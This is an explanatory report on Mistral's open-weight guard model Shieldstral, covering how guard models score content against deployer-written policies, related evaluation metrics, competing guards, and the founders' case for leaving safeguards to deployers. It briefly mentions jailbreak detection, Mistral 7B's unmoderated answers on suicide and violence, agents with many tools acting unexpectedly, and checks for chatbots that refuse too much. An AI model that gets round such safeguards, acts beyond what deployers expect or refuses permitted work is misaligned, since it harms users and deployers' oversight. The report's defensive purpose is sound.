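# Shieldstral and Mistral's open-weights approach to content moderation

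## What Shieldstral is and what a guard model does

Shieldstral is a guard model, a classifier that checks another AI model's inputs and outputs and flags content that breaks a policy. It takes text, an image or both, along with a rule that a developer has written in ordinary language, and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a violation is more likely. Mistral, a French AI company, published the model's weights (the numbers learned during training) on 4 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, including in commercial products.

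Arthur Mensch (chief executive), Guillaume Lample (chief science officer) and Timothée Lacroix (chief technology officer) founded Mistral in April 2023. Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* gives the company's mission as making frontier AI open to all. The founders have argued since 2023 that those who deploy a model should be responsible for its safeguards. The technical report *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) lists Lample as one of eleven core contributors. It lists Lacroix among more than 250 other contributors, which is little indication of how much he worked on it. Mensch is not on the author list.

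Mistral built Shieldstral from Ministral-3-3B-Base-2512, one of its own small language models, which comes with an image encoder, Pixtral, that converts pictures into a form the language model can process. The model card, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, lists twelve languages: English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Russian. Mistral trained the model on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, or very roughly 24,000 words of English. The design allows 256,000 tokens in theory, but Mistral recommends staying within the range it trained on. The "3B" in the name stands for three billion parameters, a rounded figure. The documentation page, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), gives 3.8 billion and lists the model as a public preview.

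### One exchange, checked twice

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-line conversation to show what a guard model does. A user asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America. In a typical product, the software first sends the question to the guard model, along with a list of what the product does not allow: violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning. The question breaks none of these rules, so the guard returns "safe" and the chatbot answers, telling the user to go to the zoo and steal one. The software then sends the question and reply to the guard together and asks it to judge only the reply. The guard returns "unsafe" and the number of the criminal planning category before the user sees the reply.

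It is just as common for an unsafe question to get a safe reply. In an example on the model card of a rival guard, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), a user uploads a photograph and asks how to steal money from the place it shows, and the chatbot declines. The guard labels the question unsafe and the reply safe. A deployer would have to check both questions and replies to catch both this request and the tiger reply.

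Systems differ in which messages they check. The guardrails Mistral offers with its own hosted models check only inputs, according to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026), a walkthrough for Java programmers, uses Shieldstral to check both a chatbot's inputs and its outputs. For longer conversations, Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* suggests checking the last user message and any reply to it.

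A guard model only returns a label or a score, and the surrounding software acts on it as the developer has chosen. The bluntest option is to block the message. When one of Mistral's hosted guardrails triggers, the request never reaches the chatbot and the sender gets an error code.

A second option is to pass the item to a person. OpenAI built a classifier for images of child sexual abuse that scores unfamiliar images to guide human reviewers, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026).

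The deployer can also let the message through and log it. API7, which makes software that routes traffic to AI models, calls this monitor mode and recommends it for policies that still need testing, because the log shows how many harmless messages a rule would have blocked. If the guard model gives a numerical score, the deployer can combine these options, for example by blocking everything above 0.9 and sending anything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a moderator.

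### Providers, deployers and policies

A chatbot usually involves two parties. The model provider trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. The deployer builds that model into a product and runs it for users. If a bank uses a Mistral model in its customer-service chat, Mistral is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The way a model is distributed affects who controls it. With a hosted API, the deployer's software sends requests over the internet to a model that runs on someone else's servers and under their rules. With open weights, the provider publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and change them. Many companies do both. Mistral opened its largest model, Mistral Large 4, as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights for the end of that month. Mistral offers no API for Shieldstral, only the weights, so deployers have to run it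 themselves.

Other companies can host open-weight models. OpenAI doesn't offer its open-weight gpt-oss models on its own API, but users can run them through outside hosting companies or on their own machines. Some open-weight models also come with restrictions on use. Apache 2.0 has no list of prohibited uses, but users of NVIDIA's guard model, which is also free to download, must accept Google's list because NVIDIA built it on a Google model.

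A policy is a written rule about what content a product does not allow. Many policies have little to do with danger. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of finding posts about cheating on a video-game forum and screening out fake reviews on a review site. Deployers do not have to write policies from scratch. In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of policies for products that teenagers use, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

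Most guard models use a fixed taxonomy rather than a policy of this kind. The taxonomy is a list of harm categories set during training, and the guard's user cannot rewrite it. For example, an older moderation model that Mistral hosts has a law category, which covers content that contains or tries to elicit detailed or tailored legal advice. Flagging such content makes sense for a general-purpose chatbot but is useless to a company that sells legal advice. The company can adjust the category's sensitivity or ignore the category, but it cannot redefine the category to cover, for instance, only advice on criminal cases.

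To train such a classifier, developers collect thousands of examples, label each one according to a policy, and train the classifier on the labels. As OpenAI points out, the classifier is never given the policy itself and has to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common. Changing the policy therefore requires new labels and retraining. A policy-adaptive guard takes the policy as part of its input each time, so a deployer can change the rule by editing a sentence. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform, so no single list of harms is correct for both.

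### Precision, recall and F1

Guard models make two kinds of mistake. They flag harmless content and they miss violations, and three measures describe how often.

Suppose 100 messages arrive and 20 break the policy. The guard flags 25, of which 15 are violations and 10 are harmless.

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are true violations: 15 of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of violations that the guard flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
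- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here that is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35, or about 67%.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that the guard classifies correctly, would be 85% in this example. But a guard that never flagged anything would reach 80%, since 80 of the 100 messages are harmless. Its recall would be zero, and researchers set its F1 to zero too, which is why they prefer F1 here. As a harmonic mean, F1 also stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a guard cannot get a good F1 if either is low.

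A deployer can trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the software flags content. With a higher threshold, the same guard might flag only 10 messages, 9 of them real violations. Precision rises to 90%, recall drops to 45%, and F1 falls to 60%. Calvi and colleagues got similar scores on one of their validation sets from an intermediate version of Shieldstral that they had trained on public data alone: 90.8% precision, 46.0% recall and an F1 of 61.1%.

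Better classifiers can improve precision or recall without worsening the other. Technopolis News reported that in early tests with partner companies, OpenAI's abuse-image classifier flagged 48% fewer images but caught the same number of abusive ones, so recall was unchanged and precision nearly doubled.

F1 has two weaknesses as a basis for choosing a guard. It weights precision and recall equally, although missing a suicide threat is worse than wrongly blocking a joke. It also depends on how common violations are. The first guard above catches 75% of violations and wrongly flags one in eight harmless messages. If it checked 10,000 messages containing the same 20 violations, it would still catch 15, but it would also raise about 1,250 false alarms, and its precision would fall from 60% to just over 1%. Test sets tend to contain a far higher share of violations than ordinary traffic, so precision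 is likely to be lower in use than on a benchmark.

### Guard models since 2023

Before December 2023, developers who wanted to filter a chatbot mostly used tools made for moderating online comments, such as Google's Perspective API and the moderation services of OpenAI and Microsoft. Inan and colleagues at Meta listed four problems with using these tools on chatbots. The tools did not distinguish a user's requests from an AI system's answers, and each enforced one fixed policy. They were available only as hosted APIs, so nobody outside the companies that ran them could retrain them. They also ran on small, older models.

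Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard, a language model with seven billion parameters and published weights, to output "safe" or "unsafe". The training data came from a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house testers had labelled under six categories of harm. Llama Guard took its list of categories as part of the input, and the researchers reported success with swapping in new policies without further training. The idea of a policy that the user can rewrite therefore dates from the start of this line of models.

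Later guards differ in whether they use fixed categories or a policy written by the developer. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, the first guard in its Qwen model family, in September 2025, with fixed categories and risk levels (Qwen, 2025). A month later OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a developer's policy and reasons through it in writing before giving a verdict. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 followed in June 2026 and can use either a standard list or a custom policy.

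Calvi and colleagues compare Shieldstral with ten guard models. They count a guard as adaptive if its makers designed it for policies that change at the time of use.

| Guard model | Year | Parameters | Input | Output | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | 9 billion | Text | Score | Yes |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 7 billion | Text | Label | No |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 2025 | 4 billion | Image | Score | Yes |
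| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | Text and image | Label | No |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 2025 | 7 billion | Text | Label | No |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 8 billion | Text | Label | No |
| Nemotron-Safety | 2025 | 8 billion | Text | Label | No |
| OmniGuard | 2025 | 7 billion | Text, image and other media | Reasoning and label | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 billion | Text | Reasoning and label | Yes |
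| Nemotron 3.5 | 2026 | 4 billion | Text and image | Label | Yes |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | 3 billion | Text and image | Score | Yes |

Four of the ten models were already adaptive, so Shieldstral's novelty is its combination of features. It is the smallest model in the table, and only Nemotron 3.5 also checks both text and images against the deployer's own policy. However, Nemotron 3.5 returns a label, so the deployer cannot adjust the threshold.

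Developers need to know whether a model this small applies an unfamiliar policy well enough to rely on, and what it takes to run. Shieldstral also bears on the argument Mistral's founders have made since 2023 for leaving safeguards to deployers. That argument is easier to defend when deployers can get a good guard for free. It is less clear whether Shieldstral supports it any further, because deployers can also switch off a guard they control.

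## Mistral's case for leaving safeguards to deployers

Mistral began arguing about safeguards on 27 September 2023, the day it announced its first model. In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier*, published that day, it objected that a closed API leaves generated content "fully under the control of the API provider". Developers who have the weights, it wrote, "can customise the guardrails and the editorial tone they desire". Guardrails are the rules and filters that limit what an AI system will produce.

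Mistral also published weights because it thought a community of outside developers was the most reliable defence against censorship and bias, and because it expected public institutions and companies to audit open models for flaws and detect misuse. It did not discuss developers who might use the weights to remove the guardrails.

### Mistral 7B and its critics

Critics soon asked about the missing guardrails in the new model, Mistral 7B, which has seven billion parameters. Mistral distributed it as a torrent, a file that users' computers pass to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled a list of 178 questions with the model's answers. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*, which draws on his list and the outlet's own tests, the model would discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and give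 instructions for suicide or for killing one's wife. Its refusals were inconsistent, since it would not explain how to beat a wife but listed seven steps for attacking a woman in the street.

Röttger's main complaint was about disclosure. Mistral's public statements did not mention safety, so he concluded that the company had either run no safety tests or chosen not to publish them. He told 404 Media that if Mistral wanted to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start, especially as it was promoting the model as an alternative to Meta's Llama 2, whose developers had made safety a key design principle. Mistral later added a note to its release page, where it wrote that the version tuned to follow instructions "does not have any moderation mechanism" and that it looked forward to working with the community on guardrails.

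Mensch responded to the criticism at a conference a week after the release. "It was not a mistake," he said, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the best route to safety was to build a model that can answer any prompt and then tell it what it may and may not answer. He compared Mistral's models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as useful software. He said responsibility for distributing AI systems safely "lies with the application maker", and that companies like Mistral should be responsible for giving developers the tools to put guardrails on models.

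Mensch's defense of releasing an unmoderated model only partly answered Röttger, who had mostly objected that Mistral did not disclose the lack of moderation. The note on the release page belatedly addressed that objection. Sifted reported no comment from Mensch on whether Mistral had tested the model for safety.

Mensch also accepted that Mistral owed developers safety tools, which gave critics a standard to hold the company to. That duty is larger than his comparison to a programming language implies, because few people expect the designers of a language to supply a malware scanner with it.

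### The founders' statements from 2023 to 2026

Over the following months, Mensch applied the same comparison to regulation. *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024) republished a December 2023 podcast interview in which he complained that people confuse models with applications. He saw no point in regulating a model, which he called "just a mathematical tool".

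In May 2024 he told TIME that nobody had banned the programming language C because people could write malware with it. He saw benefits but no risks in releasing models openly, although he thought it important to control the quality of the applications companies put on the market. He answered "Not in the foreseeable future" when asked whether Mistral might ever discover capabilities in a model that would make it withhold the weights.

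Mensch was more cautious about voices and images than about text. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Gil asked him in 2024 about deepfakes and whether Mistral would work on voice. Mensch called generating anything other than text "a bit more of a trap on the safety side" and said Mistral had avoided it. He argued that text never enables very harmful behaviour, and that misinformation is limited by how far it spreads rather than by how much of it people can write. His case for unmoderated models in this period therefore rested partly on a belief that text is fairly harmless, as well as on the neutrality of tools. Mistral has since moved into voice, and in March 2026 it launched Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model.

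Mistral's other two founders have said much less about safeguards. Lample's public argument for open weights is mainly about access, and he discussed it in Latent Space's *Mistral* (2026), a podcast interview from 30 March. According to Buteau's summary of his interviews, Lample thinks it would limit both research and public access if a few companies kept the strongest models closed. *Shieldstral*, to which Lample was a core contributor, goes further and claims that guards with fixed categories cannot adapt to the needs of different deployments.

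Lacroix has said little in public about safeguards. The host of The MAD Podcast asked him how Mistral positions itself against OpenAI and Anthropic in *Mistral AI vs. Silicon Valley* (released 12 February 2026), his first appearance on an American podcast. "The term we use is control," Lacroix replied, though he was not talking about moderation. He said that a company's expertise should remain its own, so customers can change and extend Mistral's software once they have it, and they own any changes to the model.

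By the summer of 2026, Mensch was talking less about what models may say and more about who can monitor a customer's AI or switch it off. On 5 July, *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported on a LinkedIn post in which he warned that closed providers were forcing customers to let them retain data and were gaining "immense leverage" over those customers' businesses. He also claimed that some AI labs use this information to target their most successful customers. Stan found some basis for the complaint about data retention but noted that Mensch offered no evidence for the second claim.

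At a conference in Paris the same month, Mensch argued that without widespread open-source AI, a few companies would become "state-like" and use their power to stop anyone from competing. WIRED reported the speech in August and linked its appeal to the Trump administration's June restrictions on distributing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had shown European companies how they might lose access.

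In September, Mensch told CNBC that the American debate about AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He was speaking a day after OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had not met its safety standards (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He said that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, can do things nobody expects when they have many tools. He added that companies need systems to contain them, and that Mistral gives its business customers systems for monitoring them. This extends to agents the duty he accepted for chatbots in 2023.

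### The argument in five premises

The founders made this case in pieces and for different audiences. Put together, it has five premises.

1. What counts as harmful depends on the product and its audience. The company wrote in Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) that undesirable content is "very specific to a given context", and it made the same point when it released Shieldstral.
2. The deployer knows the product and the audience better than the model provider does. The founders tend to assume this rather than argue for it. Shieldstral's design depends on it, because the deployer writes the policy.
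3. Control is real only if the deployer holds the weights. In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, Mensch said that companies building applications need to own the technology deeply, and that the only way to do so is to have access to "the entire stack".
4. Responsibility for safe use therefore lies with the deployer. This was Mensch's position in October 2023, when he defended Mistral 7B.
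5. The provider owes deployers good tools. Mensch accepted this in the same interview.

Premise 4 is a conclusion from the first three. It also needs an assumption that the founders do not state explicitly, that whoever knows a product best and can change its safeguards should be responsible for them.

Mensch's comparison with programming languages is a separate argument for premise 4. If a model is a neutral tool, its maker is not responsible for how people use it, regardless of who knows the audience or holds the weights. So a critic who rejects the comparison still has to answer the first three premises.

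Premise 3 could refer to the weights of the chatbot, the guard or both. A deployer can run Shieldstral on its own hardware to check a chatbot that another company hosts. The deployer then controls that filter, but the chatbot's provider still decides what the chatbot itself refuses to do. The founding post was about the chatbot's weights, but Shieldstral gives deployers only the guard's weights.

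Deployers can also hold weights that Mistral has not published. Mensch told Gil that Mistral shipped the weights of commercial models to some customers and let them modify those models as they would open ones. Those customers had the control that premise 3 describes, so the premise supports licensing weights to deployers as much as publishing them for everyone. The case for publication needs other reasons, such as the outside audits Mistral wrote about in 2023 or Lample's point about access.

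### Mistral's moderation tools, from a prompt to a guard model

Mistral offered its first safety tools in October 2023. The paper *Mistral 7B* (Jiang et al., 2023) described two of them. One was a safety prompt, a short instruction that the deployer puts before the conversation. It told the model to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. With the prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in the researchers' test.

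The other tool was a self-check, in which the deployer asks Mistral 7B itself to judge whether a prompt or an answer is acceptable or falls into a category such as illegal activity, hateful or violent content, or unqualified advice. On a balanced set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the researchers reported 99.4% precision and 95.6% recall. They counted acceptable prompts as positives, so the recall figure means that the self-check wrongly rejected 4.4% of acceptable prompts. Tests of guard models usually count violations as positives instead.

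Deployers had full control over both tools. They could rewrite the safety prompt, change the categories or use neither tool, and Mistral would not know. But they also had to moderate content with a general-purpose model that Mistral had not built for the task.

Mistral released its hosted Moderation API on 7 November 2024, thirteen months after Mensch said that providers owe developers tools. The API runs a language model that Mistral trained to sort text into nine categories, including unqualified advice and personal information. Developers can submit a single text or a conversation, in which case the model classifies the last message using the earlier ones as context. Mistral trained the model particularly on eleven languages and also used the API to moderate its own chatbot, Le Chat.

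Deployers got a filter that Mistral used for its own product, along with Mistral's definitions of harm. Mistral invited them to tailor the tool to their own safety standards, but they could not rewrite the categories. They also had to send every message they wanted checked to Mistral's servers. A company that shared Mensch's later worries about closed providers and customer data would have had reason to hesitate.

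In March 2026 Mistral released a successor, Moderation 2, along with custom guardrails for its hosted models. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026), the new classifier is free, accepts up to 128,000 tokens and detects jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. The guardrails run the check so that developers don't have to, but Mistral kept control of the classifier and its categories.

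Shieldstral, released five months later, moved almost all of this to the deployer, who holds the weights, writes the policy, sets the threshold and can keep the data on its own machines. Mistral still chose the training examples and labels, which influence how the model interprets any policy. Mistral cannot correct or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

| Date | Release | What stayed with Mistral | What the deployer controlled |
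|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B, without moderation | Choice of training data | The model and all moderation |
| October 2023 | Safety prompt and self-check | Nothing beyond the suggested wording | Whether to use them, and how to change them |
| November 2024 | Moderation API | Weights, servers and nine category definitions | Whether to use it, and how strictly |
| March 2026 | Moderation 2 and custom guardrails | Weights, servers and category definitions | Which checks to apply, and how strictly |
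| August 2026 | Shieldstral | Choice of training data and labels | Weights, policy, threshold and hardware |

Mistral moved unevenly towards deployer control. Its 2023 tools satisfied premise 3, since deployers held the weights, but only weakly satisfied premise 5. Its hosted services of 2024 and 2026 satisfied premise 5 better, but Mistral kept the moderation model's weights. Shieldstral is the first of these releases to offer both a purpose-built tool and its weights, nearly three years after Mensch accepted the duty to supply tools.

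### Closed models and commercial interest

For much of this period, Mistral did not publish the weights of its best models. In its founding post, it had said it would sell proprietary models alongside its open ones, but had promised customers the weights and source code of the proprietary models too. By the spring of 2024, its most capable models were behind an API. Mensch told TIME that Mistral's approach had not changed, because it had always meant to charge for some premium features. He told Gil that the closed models were then "much stronger" than the open ones.

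Mistral continued to release both open and proprietary models. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Mistral boasted on a Silicon Valley billboard that most of its models were "actually" open, a dig at Meta's more restrictive licences, while it earned money from proprietary models and subscriptions. That June, according to Contrary Research, it launched two reasoning models, Magistral Small, which it released under Apache 2.0, and Magistral Medium, whose weights it did not release. In early 2026, Willison found that one of Mistral's Voxtral speech-recognition models was available to download and another was available only through the API.

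Under premise 3, customers who could reach a model only through the API had no real control, which was the position Mistral had criticised in 2023. The company had commercial reasons for restricting access this way, since Mensch saw no safety risk in publishing weights.

The policy changed in 2026. LabIndex lists Mistral Medium 3.5, which Mistral called its flagship, as an open-weight release from 29 April under a modified MIT licence. Mensch committed the company to open weights in June. Mistral Large 4 became available to download on 29 October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026).

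Mistral profits when businesses accept its argument. Mensch told TIME in 2024 that developers adopt the open models for free, and some later pay for Mistral's platform or optimised models to put their work into production. According to WIRED, the company also sells custom models and cloud access and sends engineers to work inside client organisations. WIRED called Mensch's case for open source "self-serving, but effective" and reported that Mistral's revenue had grown twentyfold in a year.

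The July LinkedIn post, in which Mensch advised companies to keep their data in open systems and train their own models, fits this business closely. Stan pointed out that this advice also promotes two Mistral products, Studio and the model-customisation platform Forge. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* judged his arguments valid but noted that Mistral could not compete with the best American models on raw performance. A company in that position does better if customers choose models for control rather than performance. Shieldstral is part of the same sales effort, since Mistral built it on Forge and used its announcement to advertise the platform.

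Mistral also benefits if deployers are responsible for safeguards, because it can spend less on deciding what its models may say and deployers have to answer for more of the misuse. The same view of responsibility supports lighter regulation of model providers. During the debate over the EU's AI Act, Mensch argued that lawmakers should regulate how others use general-purpose models instead of the models themselves. He would have reason to make these arguments even if they were unsound, so his confidence in them is weak evidence for their premises.

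## How a written policy becomes a yes-or-no question

For every moderation task, Shieldstral reads a document and answers one yes-or-no question about it, so a deployer has to turn each rule into a question before the model can apply it. This is easy for a rule against promoting violence, but some common kinds of rule do not fit the format well.

### The message the guard receives

Each request consists of a system message and a user message. The system message is always the same and tells the model to judge "whether the Document meets the requirements" in the rest of the input, answering only yes or no. The user message has three fields.

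- Instruct describes the setting and how strict to be. Mistral recommends keeping it the same across a product. A deployer can also use it to list categories of harm or define what counts as unsafe.
- Query asks one yes-or-no question about the document. It has to be a full question, such as "Does this text describe deliberate physical harm?", and not a keyword such as "violence".
- Document holds the material to judge, which can be a user's message, a chatbot's reply, both together, or an image with or without text.

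In a worked example from Mistral, a user asks a chatbot for good exercises to build core strength. The Instruct field has the guard act as a strict safety moderator with a low tolerance for harmful content. The Query is "Does this content promote physical violence?" and the Document is the user's question, labeled as written by a user. Shieldstral returned a score of 0.003, below the default threshold of 0.5, so the software would let the message through. With the same Instruct and Query, a question about how to hurt someone without getting caught scored 0.986.

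A high score indicates a violation only if the deployer words the Query so that "yes" means the content breaks the policy. If the Query is "Is this image safe from violence?", a score near 1 means that the image is harmless. The model was trained on reversed queries like this one, which according to *Shieldstral* made up about 30% of the image queries in the training data. But a deployer who used one and blocked everything above 0.5 would block the harmless images and let the violent ones through.

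### From two numbers to a score

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier the token. To get Shieldstral's safety score, the software takes only the logits for "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no, and computes

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose z_yes is 2.0 and z_no is 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) about 1.65, so the score is 7.39 ÷ 9.04, or 0.82.

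Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z_yes) gives

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

so the score depends only on the difference between the two values. Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82. Equal logits give 0.5, which means that the default threshold flags a document whenever the model finds "yes" likelier than "no". A score of 0.9 requires "yes" to lead by about 2.2, and 0.99 requires a lead of about 4.6. For the question about exercises, "no" was ahead by about 5.8.

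The programs that run language models often report log-probabilities instead of logits. A token's log-probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every token, so the difference between "yes" and "no" is the same with either measure. The formula can therefore use log-probabilities directly, as Mistral's sample code does.

The formula ignores the probability of every token except "yes" and "no". If a model gave "yes" a 4% chance and "no" a 1% chance, the score would be 0.8, even though 95% of the probability was on other tokens. This should be rare with Shieldstral, since Mistral trained it to answer with one of the two words.

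### Why one token is enough, and what it leaves out

Shieldstral processes all three fields before it produces its first token, and a yes-or-no question needs only a one-word answer. Each further token would take another pass through the network. A version of the model converted for Apple devices keeps only the "yes" and "no" outputs from a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, so it can classify but cannot write text.

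In exchange for this speed, the deployer gets no reasons for the decision. If a user appeals a block, the moderator can see the policy and a score of, say, 0.93, but not which sentence raised the score or how the model applied the rule.

The score also cannot show that a question does not apply. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". It gives the last answer both when a rule's conditions never arose and when nobody could judge the rule from the text. The paper points out that a deployer can ignore the first case but may want a person to look at the second. Shieldstral has to give both cases a score between 0 and 1, which may look like any other score.

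Answering without reasoning may also reduce accuracy. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a guard model from the Chinese company Ant Group that can answer with or without reasoning. On a test in which the policy changed from item to item, the model was right 72.0% of the time when it answered directly and 74.2% when it first reasoned through the rules one by one. Reasoning took 7.28 seconds per item, against 0.43 seconds for a direct answer. The loss for Shieldstral might be larger or smaller, because SingGuard's training included over a million written-out chains of reasoning.

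SingGuard also has a hybrid mode, which reasons only when the model's confidence in its immediate answer is low. It reached 73.8% in 0.67 seconds, getting most of the benefit of reasoning in a small part of the time. SingGuard computes that confidence the way Shieldstral computes its score, by comparing the probabilities of two opposing answers. A deployer could copy this arrangement by sending documents with middling Shieldstral scores to a larger model that explains its verdicts.

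### One format for several jobs

To check a user's message, the deployer puts it in the Document field and asks whether it breaks the rule. To check a reply, the deployer also includes the user's question, because some replies, like the one about the tiger, are clearly harmful only in context.

The same format can detect refusals if the Query is "Does the assistant refuse to answer the user's request?" A high score then indicates a refusal, which may be what the deployer wants. Deployers can run this check on harmless questions to find out whether a chatbot is too cautious.

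A query can also cover something missing from a reply. In another example from Mistral, a user says they no longer see the point in anything, and the chatbot responds with sympathy and a crisis line number. The query is whether the reply fails to provide crisis resources or gives harmful advice. The score was 0.018, so the reply passed. A filter that looked only for mentions of suicide might have flagged it.

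For an image, the deployer puts the picture in the Document field, with a caption or question if there is one. In *Shieldstral*'s training data, an image with text was labelled unsafe if either part was unsafe by itself. That rule does not cover a harmless picture and a harmless sentence that together make a harmful request. Bai and colleagues built separate test examples for that case.

### Fixed, adjustable and reasoning guards

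Guard models with a fixed taxonomy, such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, have preset questions. Qwen3Guard gives the deployer a little flexibility through a "controversial" level between safe and unsafe, which the deployer can count as either.

Mistral Moderation 2 lets deployers adjust more. It returns a score for each of eleven categories, and the deployer can set a separate threshold for each. In one of Mistral's examples, the threshold is 0.1 for sexual content and 0.3 for jailbreaking. But the category definitions are fixed. Tailored diet advice and drug doses both belong to the health category, so no threshold would allow the first and block the second. With Shieldstral, the deployer could ask "Does this reply recommend a dose of a drug?"

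Reasoning guards also accept written policies, but they can take a long one whole. *CourtGuard* (2026) includes a policy written for gpt-oss-safeguard that lists violating and allowed content under a series of headings. The section on specialised advice, for example, prohibits diagnosing a condition without stating uncertainty or suggesting a doctor, and allows general educational information. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, Nemotron 3.5 can also answer without reasoning first. In its reasoning mode, it writes a short chain of reasoning that applies the custom policy and cites the categories violated, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026).

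Such long reasoning is a problem for live chat. *LPG* (2026) presents a guard that reasons only about the parts of a policy relevant to the content, since checking it against every item would take too long.

| Approach | Examples | What the deployer can change | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed taxonomy | Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard | Little beyond how to treat borderline labels | Label |
| Fixed categories with thresholds | Mistral Moderation 2 | The threshold for each category | A score for each category |
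| Written policy with reasoning | gpt-oss-safeguard, Nemotron 3.5 in reasoning mode | The whole policy | Reasoning and a label |
| Written policy with a direct answer | Shieldstral | The question, the context and the threshold | One score |

Researchers disagree about which guards count as adaptive. Mistral's researchers include Google's ShieldGemma, but Pitis and colleagues classify it as a fixed-taxonomy guard. They classify the original Llama Guard the same way, even though users can replace its list of categories, because the replacement is still a short list rather than a free-text rule.

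### Rules that are hard to turn into questions

Shieldstral's format works best when the deployer knows in advance how one product differs from another. Eisele built a demonstration with two entry points, a public support chat and an assistant for security researchers. For the researchers' assistant, the Instruct field includes the phrase "authorized engineers in a controlled lab". The Document is a request for a plan to simulate credential stuffing, an attack that tries stolen passwords on many accounts. For the public chat, the deployer can write a different Instruct field and get a different verdict on the same request.

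Eisele's Query is whether the request is unsafe for the internal assistant, so the model has to work out what "unsafe" means there. Pitis and colleagues recommend questions that a human auditor could answer from the text alone. They accept "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" but would break up a question about whether a response complies with all relevant securities regulations. By that standard, "Does this request target a system outside the lab?" would be a better query for the research tool.

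The source of each claim also matters. The deployer wrote that the engineers are authorised, but the user wrote that the plan is for "our isolated training lab", and anyone could type that into a public chat. The Instruct field for the public chat should therefore include an instruction to the guard not to rely on such claims.

The same problem is worse for a policy with an exception, such as "medical advice is allowed if the user is a clinician". The Document rarely shows who the user is, so if the deployer writes the exception into the Instruct field, Shieldstral has to rely on what the user claims. It is safer to ask Shieldstral only whether the reply gives medical advice, and have the surrounding software ignore a "yes" when the account belongs to a verified clinician. *PL-Guard* (2026) takes this approach further by splitting a policy into separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether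 a request is harmful and whether the reply refuses it, and combining the answers with a logic program.

Exceptions that depend on the content can stay in the Instruct field. The Apple conversion's documentation gives the example of flagging the promotion of self-harm but not "help-seeking or support resources". The text shows which of the two it contains, though a guard may still get the exception wrong. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models could name exactly which rules a conversation had broken, under policies of about 20 rules each. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got the full set right in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, but in only 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or added conditions. Naming every broken rule is much harder than answering one question, so the low scores are little evidence of how well Shieldstral would do. The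 drop is more relevant because it suggests that exceptions are difficult even for a strong general model.

Guards may also apply the idea of harm they learned in training instead of the written policy. SingGuard's direct mode gave the right verdict only 54% of the time when a new rule banned content that its standard policy allowed. Deployers with unusual rules should therefore test the guard on examples before relying on it.

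Some policies require facts that are not in the Document. Mistral demonstrates a query about unverified medical claims with the statement that drinking bleach cures COVID-19, which scored 0.991. This case is easy because the claim is notorious and was very probably in the model's training data. That data would not show whether regulators approved a drug last week. The deployer can paste a list of approved treatments into the Instruct field, or ask a question that the Document alone can settle, as the policy in *CourtGuard* does by prohibiting medical advice without a disclaimer. The second option is easier to check but changes the rule, because a false claim with a disclaimer would pass.

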